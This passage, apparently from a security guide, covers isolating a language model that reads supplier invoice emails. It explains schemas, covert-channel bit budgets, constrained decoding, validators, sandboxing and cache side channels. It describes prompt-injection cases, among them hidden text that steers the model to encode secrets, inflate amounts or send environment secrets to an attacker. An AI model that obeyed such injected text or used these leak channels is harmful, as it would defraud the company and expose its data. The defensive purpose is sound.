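The zero success rates follow from the design, since the attacker's text never reaches the privileged model. Jacob and colleagues measured them mainly as a check, using one fixed attack per agent and a narrow definition of success. For the bug-fixing agent, an attack succeeded only if the requested file appeared in the patch. An attack that tricked the quarantined model into pointing at the wrong code would count as a failure, even if the bug remained unfixed. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop misleading values and put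 such attacks outside their threat model.

Restricting the types did not measurably lower the completion rate when the agent needed a time slot or an opinion score, but lowered it by 23 percentage points when the agent had to understand a problem that someone had described in prose. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to arrive at the bug-fixing schema. An invoice record is mostly numbers and short lists, so the invoice company is probably closer to the calendar case.

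### When a small record still adds up to a large leak

Small records can add up to a lot of data. If each record can carry 41 bits, 10,000 records a day can carry 410,000 bits, or about 51 kilobytes, which is enough for a document of roughly 8,000 words.

However, the total is an upper limit, and an attacker can usually use only part of it. To extract data this way, an attacker has to influence the records and see either the records or their consequences, and the calls that produce the records have to contain a secret.

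Each email gets its own call, so an attacker who sends 20 of the day's 10,000 emails influences 20 records, or 820 bits. Most senders never see a record. They see the acknowledgement, which is the same for everyone, and perhaps a payment later. A supplier who gets paid could learn up to about 31 bits from the amount and the date, but the payment would leave a trail in the company's accounts.

Usually there is no secret to steal, because the call contains only the sender's email and the fixed instructions, and the sender already knows everything of value in them. That can change even if the design stays the same. For example, an employee might forward a supplier's email to the invoice mailbox and add a comment that the company would pay up to 60,000 euros to settle a dispute. Instructions hidden in the supplier's email could then direct the model to encode that figure in the due date.

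Capacity matters most when the secret is valuable and an attacker can see the records. If an engineer put the bank account numbers of all 200 suppliers in the prompt, they would total about 12,000 bits. An attacker who could read the records, for example on a supplier portal, would need about 300 of them to extract all the account numbers. An attacker who could see only whether each email succeeded or failed would need about 12,000 emails.

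Removing the secret is therefore better than shrinking the record. If the secret has to stay, the company can at least limit how fast it leaks. Metere points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so he aims to make stealing a key or a customer record too slow to be useful. His monitor gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a fixed rate. It deducts from the allowance for each suspicious message, based on how much information the message could hide, and delays or cancels such messages once the allowance runs out.

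It is hard to estimate how much information an ordinary message could hide, but a fixed schema lets the company calculate the maximum. If each outside party can see the effects of at most ten records a day, that party can learn at most 410 bits a day from the records' contents. Timing and other side channels would need their own limits.

### Text that the business really needs

Sometimes a note field exists only because nobody has listed what people write in it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies models that analyse security logs, tests a defence that limits the model to three verdicts (benign, suspicious or malicious) and three pre-written sentences of advice. Readers still get a full sentence, but the two choices together carry only 3.2 bits. The invoice company could do the same with sentences such as "The invoice refers to an attachment that is missing." An attacker could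 still make the model choose the wrong sentence, just as hidden text in a log could turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

Other text, such as an invoice number, can't be limited to a fixed list of values. The company can't drop the number, because suppliers expect to see it on the payment. Instead, the company can have ordinary code copy the number, keep it behind an opaque reference, or show it only to a person.

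Copying works when the code can find the text, and it can find many invoice numbers by a pattern the company knows from earlier invoices. Where the pattern fails, the company could use line numbers, as the bug-fixing agent of Jacob and colleagues does. The model returns a line number, and ordinary code copies that line from the email. Injection can then change which line the code copies, but not the text of that line. The code should copy only from text that a human reader would see, or the attacker can direct it to a hidden line. Copying keeps the model from altering a value, but the copied text is still untrusted and no safer for another model to read. An invoice number that reads PRE-APPROVED-PAY-NOW in the email will read the same in the copy.

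An opaque reference lets the payment system put the invoice number on the bank transfer without showing the number to any model. This works well for text that only accompanies a payment, but badly for text that determines where something is sent, such as the recipient's address in the example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

Showing the text to a person works well for complaints, unusual terms and anything else that needs judgement. The employee should see it as plain text, without working links or images, next to the original email. But people also follow instructions, as the fake priority action in Barracuda's invoice case showed. An employee who reads the note therefore shouldn't be able to change a supplier's bank account based on it.

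### What happened when a quarantined model passed on summaries

One shortcut is to have the quarantined model summarise the text and warn it not to repeat any instructions. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes this design among four defences. Its quarantined model has no tools and summarises whatever the other model's tools return. It is prompted to describe any instructions neutrally, copy only plain facts such as filenames and numbers, and flag suspicious content with a warning, but no schema limits the summary. The isolated model in *SPA* (2026) also has no tools, but the API enforces an output schema on each reply, and the model is prompted to return the schema's explicit failure value, if it has one, when it can't complete the task.

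Hagag and colleagues measured the following changes in attack success:

| Attack | Model | No defence | Quarantined summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User asks a browser agent to do something harmful | Qwen3-235B | 36% | 9% |
| User asks for malware | GPT-4o | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| One compromised agent inserts a vulnerability into code | GPT-5.4 | 72% | 48% |
| Two agents collude to insert one | GPT-5.4 | 30% | 24% |

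The differences in the malware and collusion results could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals for the compromised agent overlap slightly. A separate model that screened each action did much better against the compromised agent, cutting the rate from 72% to 12%. Hagag and colleagues think the summaries failed against malware requests because they preserved the meaning of the code. They also warn that the defences would probably do worse against an attacker who adapts than they did against the fixed attack templates.

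In these tests, the harmful instructions came from the user or from the agent's own prompt, whereas a hostile supplier would hide them in the content the ingestion model reads. The framework supports such attacks, but Hagag and colleagues didn't include them in these experiments, so the invoice company can't use the results to estimate how often an injected instruction would survive a summary. That rate matters little under the worst-case assumption, because an attacker who controls the quarantined model also controls what the summary says.

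The finding that summarising reduces performance is easier to apply to other systems. On a coding task in which several agents fixed different issues in the same repository, summaries lowered the share of issues resolved by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0) even without an attack. None of the other three defences detectably lowered it. The drop is smaller than the 23 points the bug-fixing agent lost with typed fields, although the two studies used different tasks and models. Free text may well preserve more of what a coding agent needs. For an invoice, a summary would probably add little, because a typed record can hold nearly everything the payment system uses.

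### Finding the fields that need no model

An attacker can't use the ingestion model to corrupt a field that the model never writes. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a simple way to find such fields. The project turned logs from industrial shifts into structured summaries for the next crew and compliance staff. In the first version, one prompt produced the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had actual content in every required section.

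The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and asked whether it had "a 1:1 mapping to a value that already exists in the input". More than half did, including timestamps, record numbers and operator-entered severity levels. The exercise took hours, and the team turned the result into a registry that marks whether code must copy each field or a model is needed.

The new pipeline follows the registry. Ordinary code copies the first group of fields from the log. The model then answers specific questions about each log entry, such as which section it belongs in, and attaches the entry's number to every answer. Ordinary code then builds the final record from the source and adds only the fields that the registry assigns to the model. If the model also returns a severity level, the code ignores it and uses the operator's. Finally, the model links each conclusion to the log entries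 that support it, a step Microsoft describes as the least validated.

The share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. In every remaining failure, the operator had recorded no system conditions in the log, so the code left some sections empty. After the team made the code state what it had examined and that it had found nothing, the share rose to 73% and then to 100%. The tests used only 15 synthetic logs, and the team fixed the pipeline in response to failures on those same logs, so the final figure is weak evidence of performance on real logs.

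Microsoft designed its method for reliability and didn't test it on hostile input, but most of it applies here. When the model returns a value for a field it isn't supposed to fill, Microsoft's code logs that value next to the correct one. The invoice company should instead log only the field's name, for the same reason that its error messages shouldn't quote rejected values. The company also doesn't need the model to return record numbers, because it sends one email per call and its code can already match each answer to its email.

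Supplier emails are messier than shift logs, but the spreadsheet would still remove some fields. The mail server has the sender's address and, as Costa and colleagues note, can authenticate it under DMARC, a standard for detecting forged senders. Code can look up the supplier from that address, although this fails if someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Code can often calculate the due date from payment terms the company has on file, such as 30 days after receipt. Removing these two fields shrinks the model's part of the record from 41 bits to about 25. The amount accounts for 22 of those, and the company will probably still need a model to read the amount from a scanned invoice in an unfamiliar layout.

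## Making sure the output matches the schema

The invoice company's model now fills three fields: whether the email is an invoice, the currency and the amount. Together they carry about 25 bits, but only if nothing else can get into the record. Prompting the model for three fields can't ensure that. Constrained decoding blocks invalid text during generation, and a validator then checks the finished reply.

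Both work from the output schema, which developers usually write in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON records:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "is_invoice": {"type": "boolean"},
    "currency": {"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["EUR", "USD", "GBP", null]},
    "amount": {"type": ["integer", "null"], "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5000000}
  },
  "required": ["is_invoice", "currency", "amount"],
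  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The amount is in cents. The null values are for emails that aren't invoices, and for invoices in a currency the company doesn't pay in.

### How constrained decoding works

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick:

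1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every permitted text.
2. A parser tracks how far the text has got in the grammar. After `"currency":"`, for example, a currency code must come next.
3. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid record and masks the rest, which sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again.
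5. It samples a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2. The mask allows the token that ends the reply only when the record is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for steps 3 and 4. If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, then the new probability is

P′(t) = P(t) / Z if the grammar allows t, and 0 otherwise.

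Suppose the text so far is `{"is_invoice":true,"currency":"` and each currency code is a single token. The model might give these probabilities:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUR | 0.60 | Yes | 0.857 |
| euros | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| USD | 0.08 | Yes | 0.114 |
| GBP | 0.02 | Yes | 0.029 |
| All others | 0.05 | No | 0 |

Here Z is 0.70, so the probability of EUR rises from 0.60 to 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.857. If the tokenizer splits EUR into "E" and "UR", the mask first allows "E" and then allows only "UR", which therefore has a new probability of 1.

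The mask works just as well when the model is following an attacker's instructions. Suppose hidden text makes the model 99% likely to start a sentence at this point. The three codes share the remaining 1%, and the software scales their probabilities up to total 100% and picks one, so the sentence never gets into the field.

When the output is a single token, masking gives the same result as sampling replies until one is valid. Over a longer record the result can differ, because the mask checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid record, not whether it leads to a likely one. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a model about to write 89,000 in a field that accepts only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead, which in an invoice would be a valid amount ten times too large.

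### What JSONSchemaBench measured

Each constrained decoding framework supports a different subset of JSON Schema's many keywords. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub, Kubernetes configuration files and function call examples. They tested four open-source frameworks (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and the grammar module of Llamacpp) and the structured-output features of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. With the open-source frameworks, a small Llama model produced one reply per schema, and each framework had 40 seconds to compile the schema and another 40 to generate the reply.

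They distinguish three measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a framework accepts without an error or a crash.
- Empirical coverage is the share for which the replies in the experiment matched the schema.
- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how far a user can rely on a framework that has accepted a schema.

The differences are largest on a set of 1,240 difficult schemas from GitHub:

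| Framework | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints, schema only in the prompt | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

Outlines did badly mainly because it timed out. OpenAI rejected most of the schemas, but its output matched every one it accepted. It also used a different model, so its row isn't strictly comparable. The invoice schema is more like the function-call schemas, where every framework accepted at least 86% and compliance rates ranged from 93% to 100%.

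A high compliance rate is limited evidence that a framework will stop an attacker, because the model in these tests was trying to follow the schema and could produce a valid record even where the framework failed to enforce a rule. An attacker would look for those unenforced rules. Geng and colleagues call a framework under-constrained if it lets through records that the schema forbids. They tested for this with the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid records in 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. Outlines did so in eight and Llamacpp in seven, but both also failed to compile at least one schema in most categories.

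These results date from early 2025, and the frameworks have probably changed since. Guidance did best among the open-source frameworks, but the Guidance project also hosts the benchmark. A company that runs its own model should therefore test its own schema, using replies written to break each rule.

### What the main providers enforce in 2026

Most companies will use a provider's built-in feature instead of running their own framework. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees replies that match the schema, but later narrows this to "most cases". OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that the model will always follow the schema, but then lists exceptions. Google's *Structured outputs* promises "predictable, type-safe results" and still tells developers to validate the values.

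Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema:

| Limit | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice from a fixed list | Yes, except capitalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest and largest number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pattern for a string | Simple patterns | Yes | Not listed |
| Longest string | No | Not listed | Not listed |
| Most items in an array | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's API would reject the invoice schema above because it contains a minimum and a maximum. The company processing the invoices could instead ask for the amount as a string of one to seven digits and have the validator enforce the exact limit. Just deleting the minimum and maximum would be worse, since an unlimited integer can encode text. OpenAI supports number ranges and patterns on its standard models but not on fine-tuned ones, so a company that fine-tunes a model to read invoices better couldn't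 use them. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes the update that added number ranges.

Anthropic and OpenAI both return an error for an unsupported schema keyword, which is the safest response because a developer sees it immediately. Databricks' *Structured outputs*, which covers models the company hosts, lists maxLength among the keywords its service doesn't enforce. A developer who relied on maxLength to limit a note to 200 characters could therefore receive a longer one.

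Even with a supported schema, some replies won't match. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason, but the call still returns the usual success code, and the text may not fit the schema. An attacker can try to make an invoice fail by provoking a refusal. A compromised model could also put a message in the refusal's free text, so the company's code should discard that text.

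A reply can also reach the token limit and stop in the middle of the record. Both providers flag this, and Anthropic suggests retrying with a higher limit. A three-field record should never come close to the company's cap of 400 tokens, so if a reply is cut off, the email probably contains something unusual.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee that values from a fixed list will keep their capitalisation, so a reply can differ from every listed value without causing an error. The grammar that constrains the output also covers only the model's final answer, not its thinking or tool calls. Code that saves the whole response would therefore save unconstrained text along with the record.

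Providers' software can also have bugs. In *Structured output ignoring schema field names*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini sometimes renamed the field score_awarded to "mark" or "grade". Nobody appears to have confirmed the cause, but any validator would have caught the wrong names.

### What the validator checks

The invoice company needs a validator, even though OpenAI advertises its feature as removing the need to validate badly formatted replies. The company's payment system relies on the limits, and the provider's grammar omits some of them. An engineer might also switch providers, or turn the feature off while fixing a bug and forget to turn it back on. The validator is a short program that the company controls and can test without calling a model. An application whose users only want to avoid crashes may not need one.

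It should first check that the reply ended normally and isn't too long, and then apply these checks:

| Check | Example of a reply it rejects |
| --- | --- |
| Strict parsing | A valid record followed by a sentence |
| Duplicate keys | `{"amount": 420000, "amount": 4800000}` |
| Extra fields | A fourth field called "note" |
| Length | An amount with 400 digits |
| Unicode | A currency code spelled with a Cyrillic E |
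| Ranges | An amount of -420000 |
| Rules across fields | An email that isn't an invoice but has an amount |

Duplicate keys are dangerous because JSON parsers treat them differently. Python's standard parser keeps the last value without raising an error, while others keep the first or report an error. If the validator and the payment system use different parsers, the validator can approve 4,200 euros while the payment system pays 48,000. The check for duplicate keys has to happen during parsing, since the parsed record no longer shows that there were two amounts.

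JSON Schema allows extra fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to false. Without that setting, the model can add a text field of any length to the record.

The validator should decode escape sequences before comparing values, because JSON can encode the letter E as `\u0045`. An exact comparison is enough for a field whose allowed values form a fixed list. If the provider doesn't guarantee capitalisation, the validator can ignore case but should return the spelling from its own list. A text field such as an invoice number needs a list of permitted characters, because it could otherwise contain characters that a model can read but a clerk can't see.

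JSON Schema's format keyword can require a string to be a date, but many validators ignore it unless the programmer turns on format checks, as Geng and colleagues did for their tests. Without those checks, a validator may accept "pay today" where the schema asks for a date.

Rules that involve more than one field usually belong in ordinary code. If is_invoice is false, the currency and the amount must both be null, which also reduces the output's capacity by about one bit. If is_invoice is true, both must have a value, so an invoice in Swiss francs produces the failure value and goes to a clerk. The maximum amount should probably depend on the currency too, since 50,000 pounds is worth more than 50,000 euros.

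When a record passes, the validator writes a new one from the parsed values, which also closes the covert channels in key order and spacing. The payment system then never parses the model's own text. When any check fails, the validator should return the failure value instead of repairing the reply, because repairing it would mean guessing what the model meant from text the attacker may have chosen. Anthropic warns that when its Java library can't convert a reply, the error message includes the whole reply, so the company using the library shouldn't log that message.

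An attacker who can write the schema can steer the model, so the schema must come from trusted code. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format to the model. The schema should also contain no private data, because Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours and protects health data in them less than health data in messages. A fixed list of the company's 200 suppliers would be a poor way to enforce the supplier field because it would put their names in the schema.

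### A valid record can be false

Take the hostile email that shows an invoice for 4,200 euros and hides a demand for 48,000. An injected model could return this record:

```json
{"is_invoice": true, "currency": "EUR", "amount": 4800000}
```

The record passes every check because it has the right fields and types, its currency is on the list, and its amount is under the limit of 50,000 euros. But the amount is wrong, and the company overpays by 43,800 euros. The validator can't detect the error because it never compares the record with the invoice. A limit high enough for ordinary invoices will still let some false amounts through.

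Even without an attacker, models produce records that match the schema but contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on questions about Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. One model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The best overall model, GPT-5.4, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and fewer than half of its records were right in every field.

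The benchmark probably understates how well models handle invoices. It marks "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American", many of its questions combine facts from two passages, and Singh and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could. But *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDFs, also found a gap between valid and correct output. In one domain, models produced valid output 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the time. On a financial reporting schema with 369 fields, none of the tested frontier models produced any valid output, which is another reason to keep the record small.

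### Whether constraints reduce accuracy

Several studies have found that models do worse when they have to answer in a fixed format. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the prompt and the format cause most of this loss, not the mask. Their proof extends the currency example to a whole answer. If Z₁ to Z_T are the totals of allowed probability at each step of the correct answer, then

P′(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

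Each Z is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. If the invoice schema had no null option, an invoice in Swiss francs would break the first assumption, and the mask would force the model to name a wrong currency.

The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which matters for safety. In the currency example, suppose EUR is correct. Without constraints, the model is right 60% of the time, gives a wrong but valid code 10% of the time, and writes something invalid the remaining 30% of the time, which the validator catches. With constraints, it is right 86% of the time and wrong 14% of the time, and the validator catches none of the errors. Constraints make the model more useful, but some failures that the validator would have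 caught now pass as incorrect records.

The experiments mostly support Nguyen and colleagues. In one of their tests, six models had to join the last letters of several names. The models reasoned freely, and a second call then extracted the answer. Constraining the second call improved accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Four did worse when they had to reason inside a constrained JSON record than when they reasoned freely first. Geng and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three reasoning tasks, and it did as well or better with each of four open-source constraint frameworks as it did without constraints.

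Small models may be an exception. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a rigid schema can use up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks and found that constraints fixed the format but left errors of meaning, and that the extent of these errors depended on the model's size.

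Most of this evidence comes from puzzles and arithmetic on open models, and none of it involves hostile text. Reading a currency from an invoice takes little reasoning, so constraints probably don't reduce accuracy on that task. The company can check by running a few hundred old invoices with and without constraints. It should score validity and accuracy separately, as *LLMStructBench* (2026) does, because better formatting could otherwise hide a loss of accuracy.

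If accuracy falls, developers often add a text field where the model explains its answer first. That would undo most of the work of limiting how much information the output can carry. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal. The model can instead reason before it starts the record, and ordinary code can discard that reasoning unread.

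## Removing tools, credentials, network access and memory

The schema and the validator limit what an attacker can put in the record. The contract also requires that the step change nothing else, and meeting that requirement depends on the program that calls the model. The invoice company starts one such program, the worker, for each email. The worker receives the email and its attachments and returns one reply. Engineers can build it from an ordinary script by removing one ability at a time.

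### Tools

The worker's request to the model should have an empty list of tools, and the worker should contain no code that executes tool requests. Even with an empty tool list, if an old payment handler is still in the script, hidden text in an email can give the model the handler's format, and the handler will run any request the model writes in it.

Tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web fetch, need to be turned off separately, because their requests leave from the provider's network, where the company's firewall can't block them. Hosted code execution would let injected instructions run programs, and it may keep files for later calls. Some hosted models search the web by default. The settings that turn these tools off can be in the request or in the account settings.

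A request without tools can still cause a fetch. Some interfaces accept the web address of an image instead of the image. If the worker passes on an address from an email, the provider downloads the image from the sender's server, which alerts the sender. The worker should send only content it already has, not addresses for the provider to fetch.

### Secrets and files

The list of suppliers and their bank accounts is already out of the prompt, but secrets in the worker's environment are easier to overlook. Programs often receive passwords and keys as environment variables, and on Linux a process can read its own variables from `/proc/self/environ`. Red Hat (2026) describes an attack that uses this file. A harmless-looking code change includes "test instructions for reviewer", which tell an AI reviewer to read the file and send its contents to the attacker's server as a diagnostic report.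 Red Hat's demonstration left out the model, so it shows what happens after an injection succeeds but doesn't measure how often injections succeed.

An ingestion model without tools can't open files, but an attacker who exploits a bug in the worker's code can. An ordinary script would have the model API key, and perhaps a database password, in its environment. The worker should start with an empty environment, and a different process should hold the key.

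A read-only file system stops the worker from leaving any files or changes behind. Without it, code running in the worker could overwrite the model's instruction file, and the model would process every later email with the altered instructions. Some libraries need temporary files, so each worker can have a small in-memory directory that is deleted when the worker exits. A read-only file system doesn't limit what the worker can read, so it should contain the worker's program files but not the mailbox or earlier invoices.

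### The route to the model

The worker has to reach the model, but Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a paper about a Linux sandbox for AI agents, point out that blocking every address except the provider's isn't sufficient, because a program can reach endpoints an attacker controls through that same address. For example, code running in the worker could use the attacker's key to upload the email to the attacker's account with the same provider. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* cites a real case in which Johann Rehberger exfiltrated user data through Anthropic's Files API.

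A safer worker has no network access except a local connection to a company-run proxy. The worker sends the proxy the email text. The proxy adds the instructions, the schema, the token limit and the model key, and sends the request to the provider. Because the proxy writes everything except the email, a compromised worker can't turn on web search or switch accounts. If the proxy only attached the key to whatever the worker sent, the key would stay secret, but a compromised worker could still do both.

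Engineers often forget two other routes. A program that can look up domain names can leak data by including it in a lookup under a domain the attacker owns. On many cloud platforms, a program can also request credentials from a metadata service on the local network. Allowing the worker to connect only to the proxy blocks both routes.

### Limits and the output pipe

Without limits on memory and processes, a small compressed attachment that expands to many gigabytes can crash the machine and every other worker on it. The parent process, which started the worker, should also stop it after a fixed time, say 25 seconds, so that the parent can release the failure value at the usual 30 seconds.

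The proxy should enforce the limit of 400 output tokens and accept only one request per worker. Otherwise a compromised worker could run up the bill with thousands of calls. If the company lets the model reason before it answers, the limit has to cover the reasoning too. Raising it to 2,000 tokens would increase the information that could leak through the bill from under 9 bits to about 11.

Finally, the worker gets one output pipe. The parent reads a limited number of bytes from it and passes them to the validator, which must run outside the worker so that an attacker who takes over the worker can't skip it. The worker can also send information through its error messages and its exit code, which carries up to 8 bits on Linux. The parent should discard the messages and treat every nonzero exit code as the same failure.

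After these steps, an attacker who controls the entire worker can do little more than one who controls only the model. Either attacker can choose a valid record, which carries about 25 bits, or force a failure.

### Code that acts before the model reads anything

Removing tools isolates the model, while most of the other steps isolate the code around it. A system with a well-isolated model can still be open to attack, because some of that code handles the email before the model does.

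PDF parsers and image decoders read complicated file formats, and many are written in languages such as C, where a malformed file can sometimes trigger a bug that runs the attacker's code. This attack works even if the model resists every prompt injection.

Link previews can affect outside systems even when the software has no bug. Preview software opens each link in the email to get the page's title. This alerts the sender, as loading a remote image does, and can also trigger actions such as confirming a subscription or approving a request. The company should turn previews off and also run its mail library without network access.

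ACM Queue's *Drill Bits* describes a simple way to confine a library. A small driver program first turns on seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a process can make to the operating system's kernel. At that point the process has only its standard input, output and error streams open. The driver then reads data from standard input, passes it to the library, and writes the result to standard output. If the library tries to open a file, the kernel kills the process.

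This restriction suits a program that converts PDFs to text, provided the program loads its fonts and other files before the restriction begins. The text it produces is still untrusted and will usually contain any instructions hidden in the PDF.

The company could instead send the PDF to the provider and let the provider's software read it. That removes one risky parser from the company's machines, but the company can't see exactly what text the model received. This makes it harder to investigate a wrong record or to copy an invoice number by line.

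### Containers, system-call filters and virtual machines

A container gives a process its own view of files, other processes and the network, but the process still uses the host's kernel, and a bug in that kernel can let an attacker escape the container. A system-call filter such as seccomp reduces this risk by blocking kernel requests that the program doesn't need. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks that kernel must still get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

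Wang and Zheng list approximate startup times for several tools:

| Tool | Kernel that handles the worker's requests | Startup time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Docker | The host's | 300 ms |
| gVisor | Mostly a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | 200 ms |
| Firecracker | The virtual machine's own | 100 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | The host's, usually behind a filter | 30 ms |
| Sandlock | The host's, behind a filter | 6 ms |

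Wang and Zheng developed Sandlock, and the benchmarks they report cover only Docker and Sandlock, so the other figures are best treated as rough.

Startup time matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, which is Sandlock's target use, but it hardly matters for invoices. Even at 300 ms each, starting 10,000 workers a day takes a total of 50 minutes, and many can start at the same time. The company can therefore choose the strongest isolation its servers can run. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, for hostile workloads on shared infrastructure. A mailbox that accepts attachments from anyone seems closer to that case than to a developer's laptop. If the servers can't run virtual machines, gVisor or a container with a strict filter is a reasonable second choice.

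Strong isolation doesn't help if the settings are loose. A virtual machine with normal internet access can still send an invoice to the attacker. Docker gives a container a network connection and a writable file system unless someone adds options such as `--network none` and `--read-only`. A Red Hat post (2026) similarly describes the company's sandboxed containers and NVIDIA OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, as covering different parts of the problem, although Red Hat has a commercial interest in customers using both.

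### State carried between documents

Even a well-isolated worker can let one email affect another if something survives between calls. Suppose a hostile email on Monday tells the model to multiply every later amount by ten. This does nothing if the model starts Tuesday's emails with an empty context, but there are several ways for Monday's text to persist:

- **Conversation history.** Some programming libraries resend earlier messages with each new one, and some providers store conversations on their servers. An engineer who reuses one conversation for the whole day puts Monday's email in front of every email that follows.
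- **Provider memory.** Some services let a model save notes and read them in later sessions. The company should use an account on which this feature is off.
- **Saved examples.** Engineers often improve accuracy by adding a few past emails and their correct records to the prompt. If one of those emails is hostile, its hidden text becomes part of the instructions for all the others. People should write the examples themselves.
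- **Reused processes.** If one worker handles many emails, an attacker who takes it over with the first can alter the records for the rest.
- **Caches of answers.** Some caches return a stored answer when a new prompt resembles an old one. An attacker could send an email that closely resembles a supplier's next invoice but contains a different amount, and the cache might return the attacker's record for the real invoice.

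The remedy is to give every document a fresh worker and a fresh context, and to delete both afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern. In the map step, a separate model call reads each document. In the reduce step, the system combines the results. To keep an injection from spreading through the reduce step, they suggest either combining the results with ordinary code in a way that tolerates a few false ones, or using a model after code has checked that the results can't contain instructions, for example by accepting only numbers.

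At the invoice company, the reduce step is the code that saves records and looks for duplicates. The effect of a false record depends on what this code calculates. One false amount can badly distort the day's total but will barely change the median.

A model with a fresh context can't determine the amount if a supplier writes "same as last month, plus 200 euros", so the invoice goes to a clerk. Starting a new process for each email can be slow if its libraries take several seconds to load. Sandlock reduces this delay by loading the libraries once and then copying the prepared process for each task. Wang and Zheng measured about 1,900 copies per second. This is safe as long as the original process never handles an email.

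A provider's batch service typically accepts many separate requests at once and returns the results later, often at a discount. The emails stay separate as long as each has its own request, unlike when several emails are put in one prompt.

### What prompt caches reveal

Providers also keep a different kind of cache, which lets them reuse calculations when two prompts begin with the same text. This saves money and makes the second reply start sooner. The model's answer should stay essentially the same, so an attacker can't use this cache to alter a record. But the shorter delay can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

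In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. In the main tests, one user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second user then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% and measured how long the reply took to start. Gu and colleagues compared 250 of these times with 250 for new random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them different customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results.

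More recent tests suggest that customers' caches stay separate when they connect to the provider directly, but that this separation can fail behind a gateway. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between separate accounts. When he sent the same kind of prompts through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, he found sharing at all three. OpenRouter used its own account for everyone, so each provider saw a single customer. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the test prompts hit another user's cache entry. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys.

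The invoice company's proxy could create the same problem if it used one key for both the invoice workers and a public chatbot. A chatbot user might then be able to test whether the company had received a certain email, but would need to control the whole prompt, including its beginning, and guess the text exactly. Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time and couldn't do it reliably. The risk therefore seems small, and a separate provider account for the invoice workers removes most of it.

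The proxy can reduce this risk further by adding a long random string between the fixed instructions and the email. A cached prompt can be reused only up to the first difference, so nobody can match the email without guessing the string. The company still gets faster and cheaper processing of the instructions. The string also fixes a problem with the list of declared exceptions, which says that the cache holds only the instructions. A provider that caches automatically may well store the email too, but no other request can reveal it without the string.

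### What packet sizes reveal

Common encryption methods hide the content of a reply but not its length, because the encrypted text is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Many applications stream replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, then sees the size and timing of each piece, which depend on the text.

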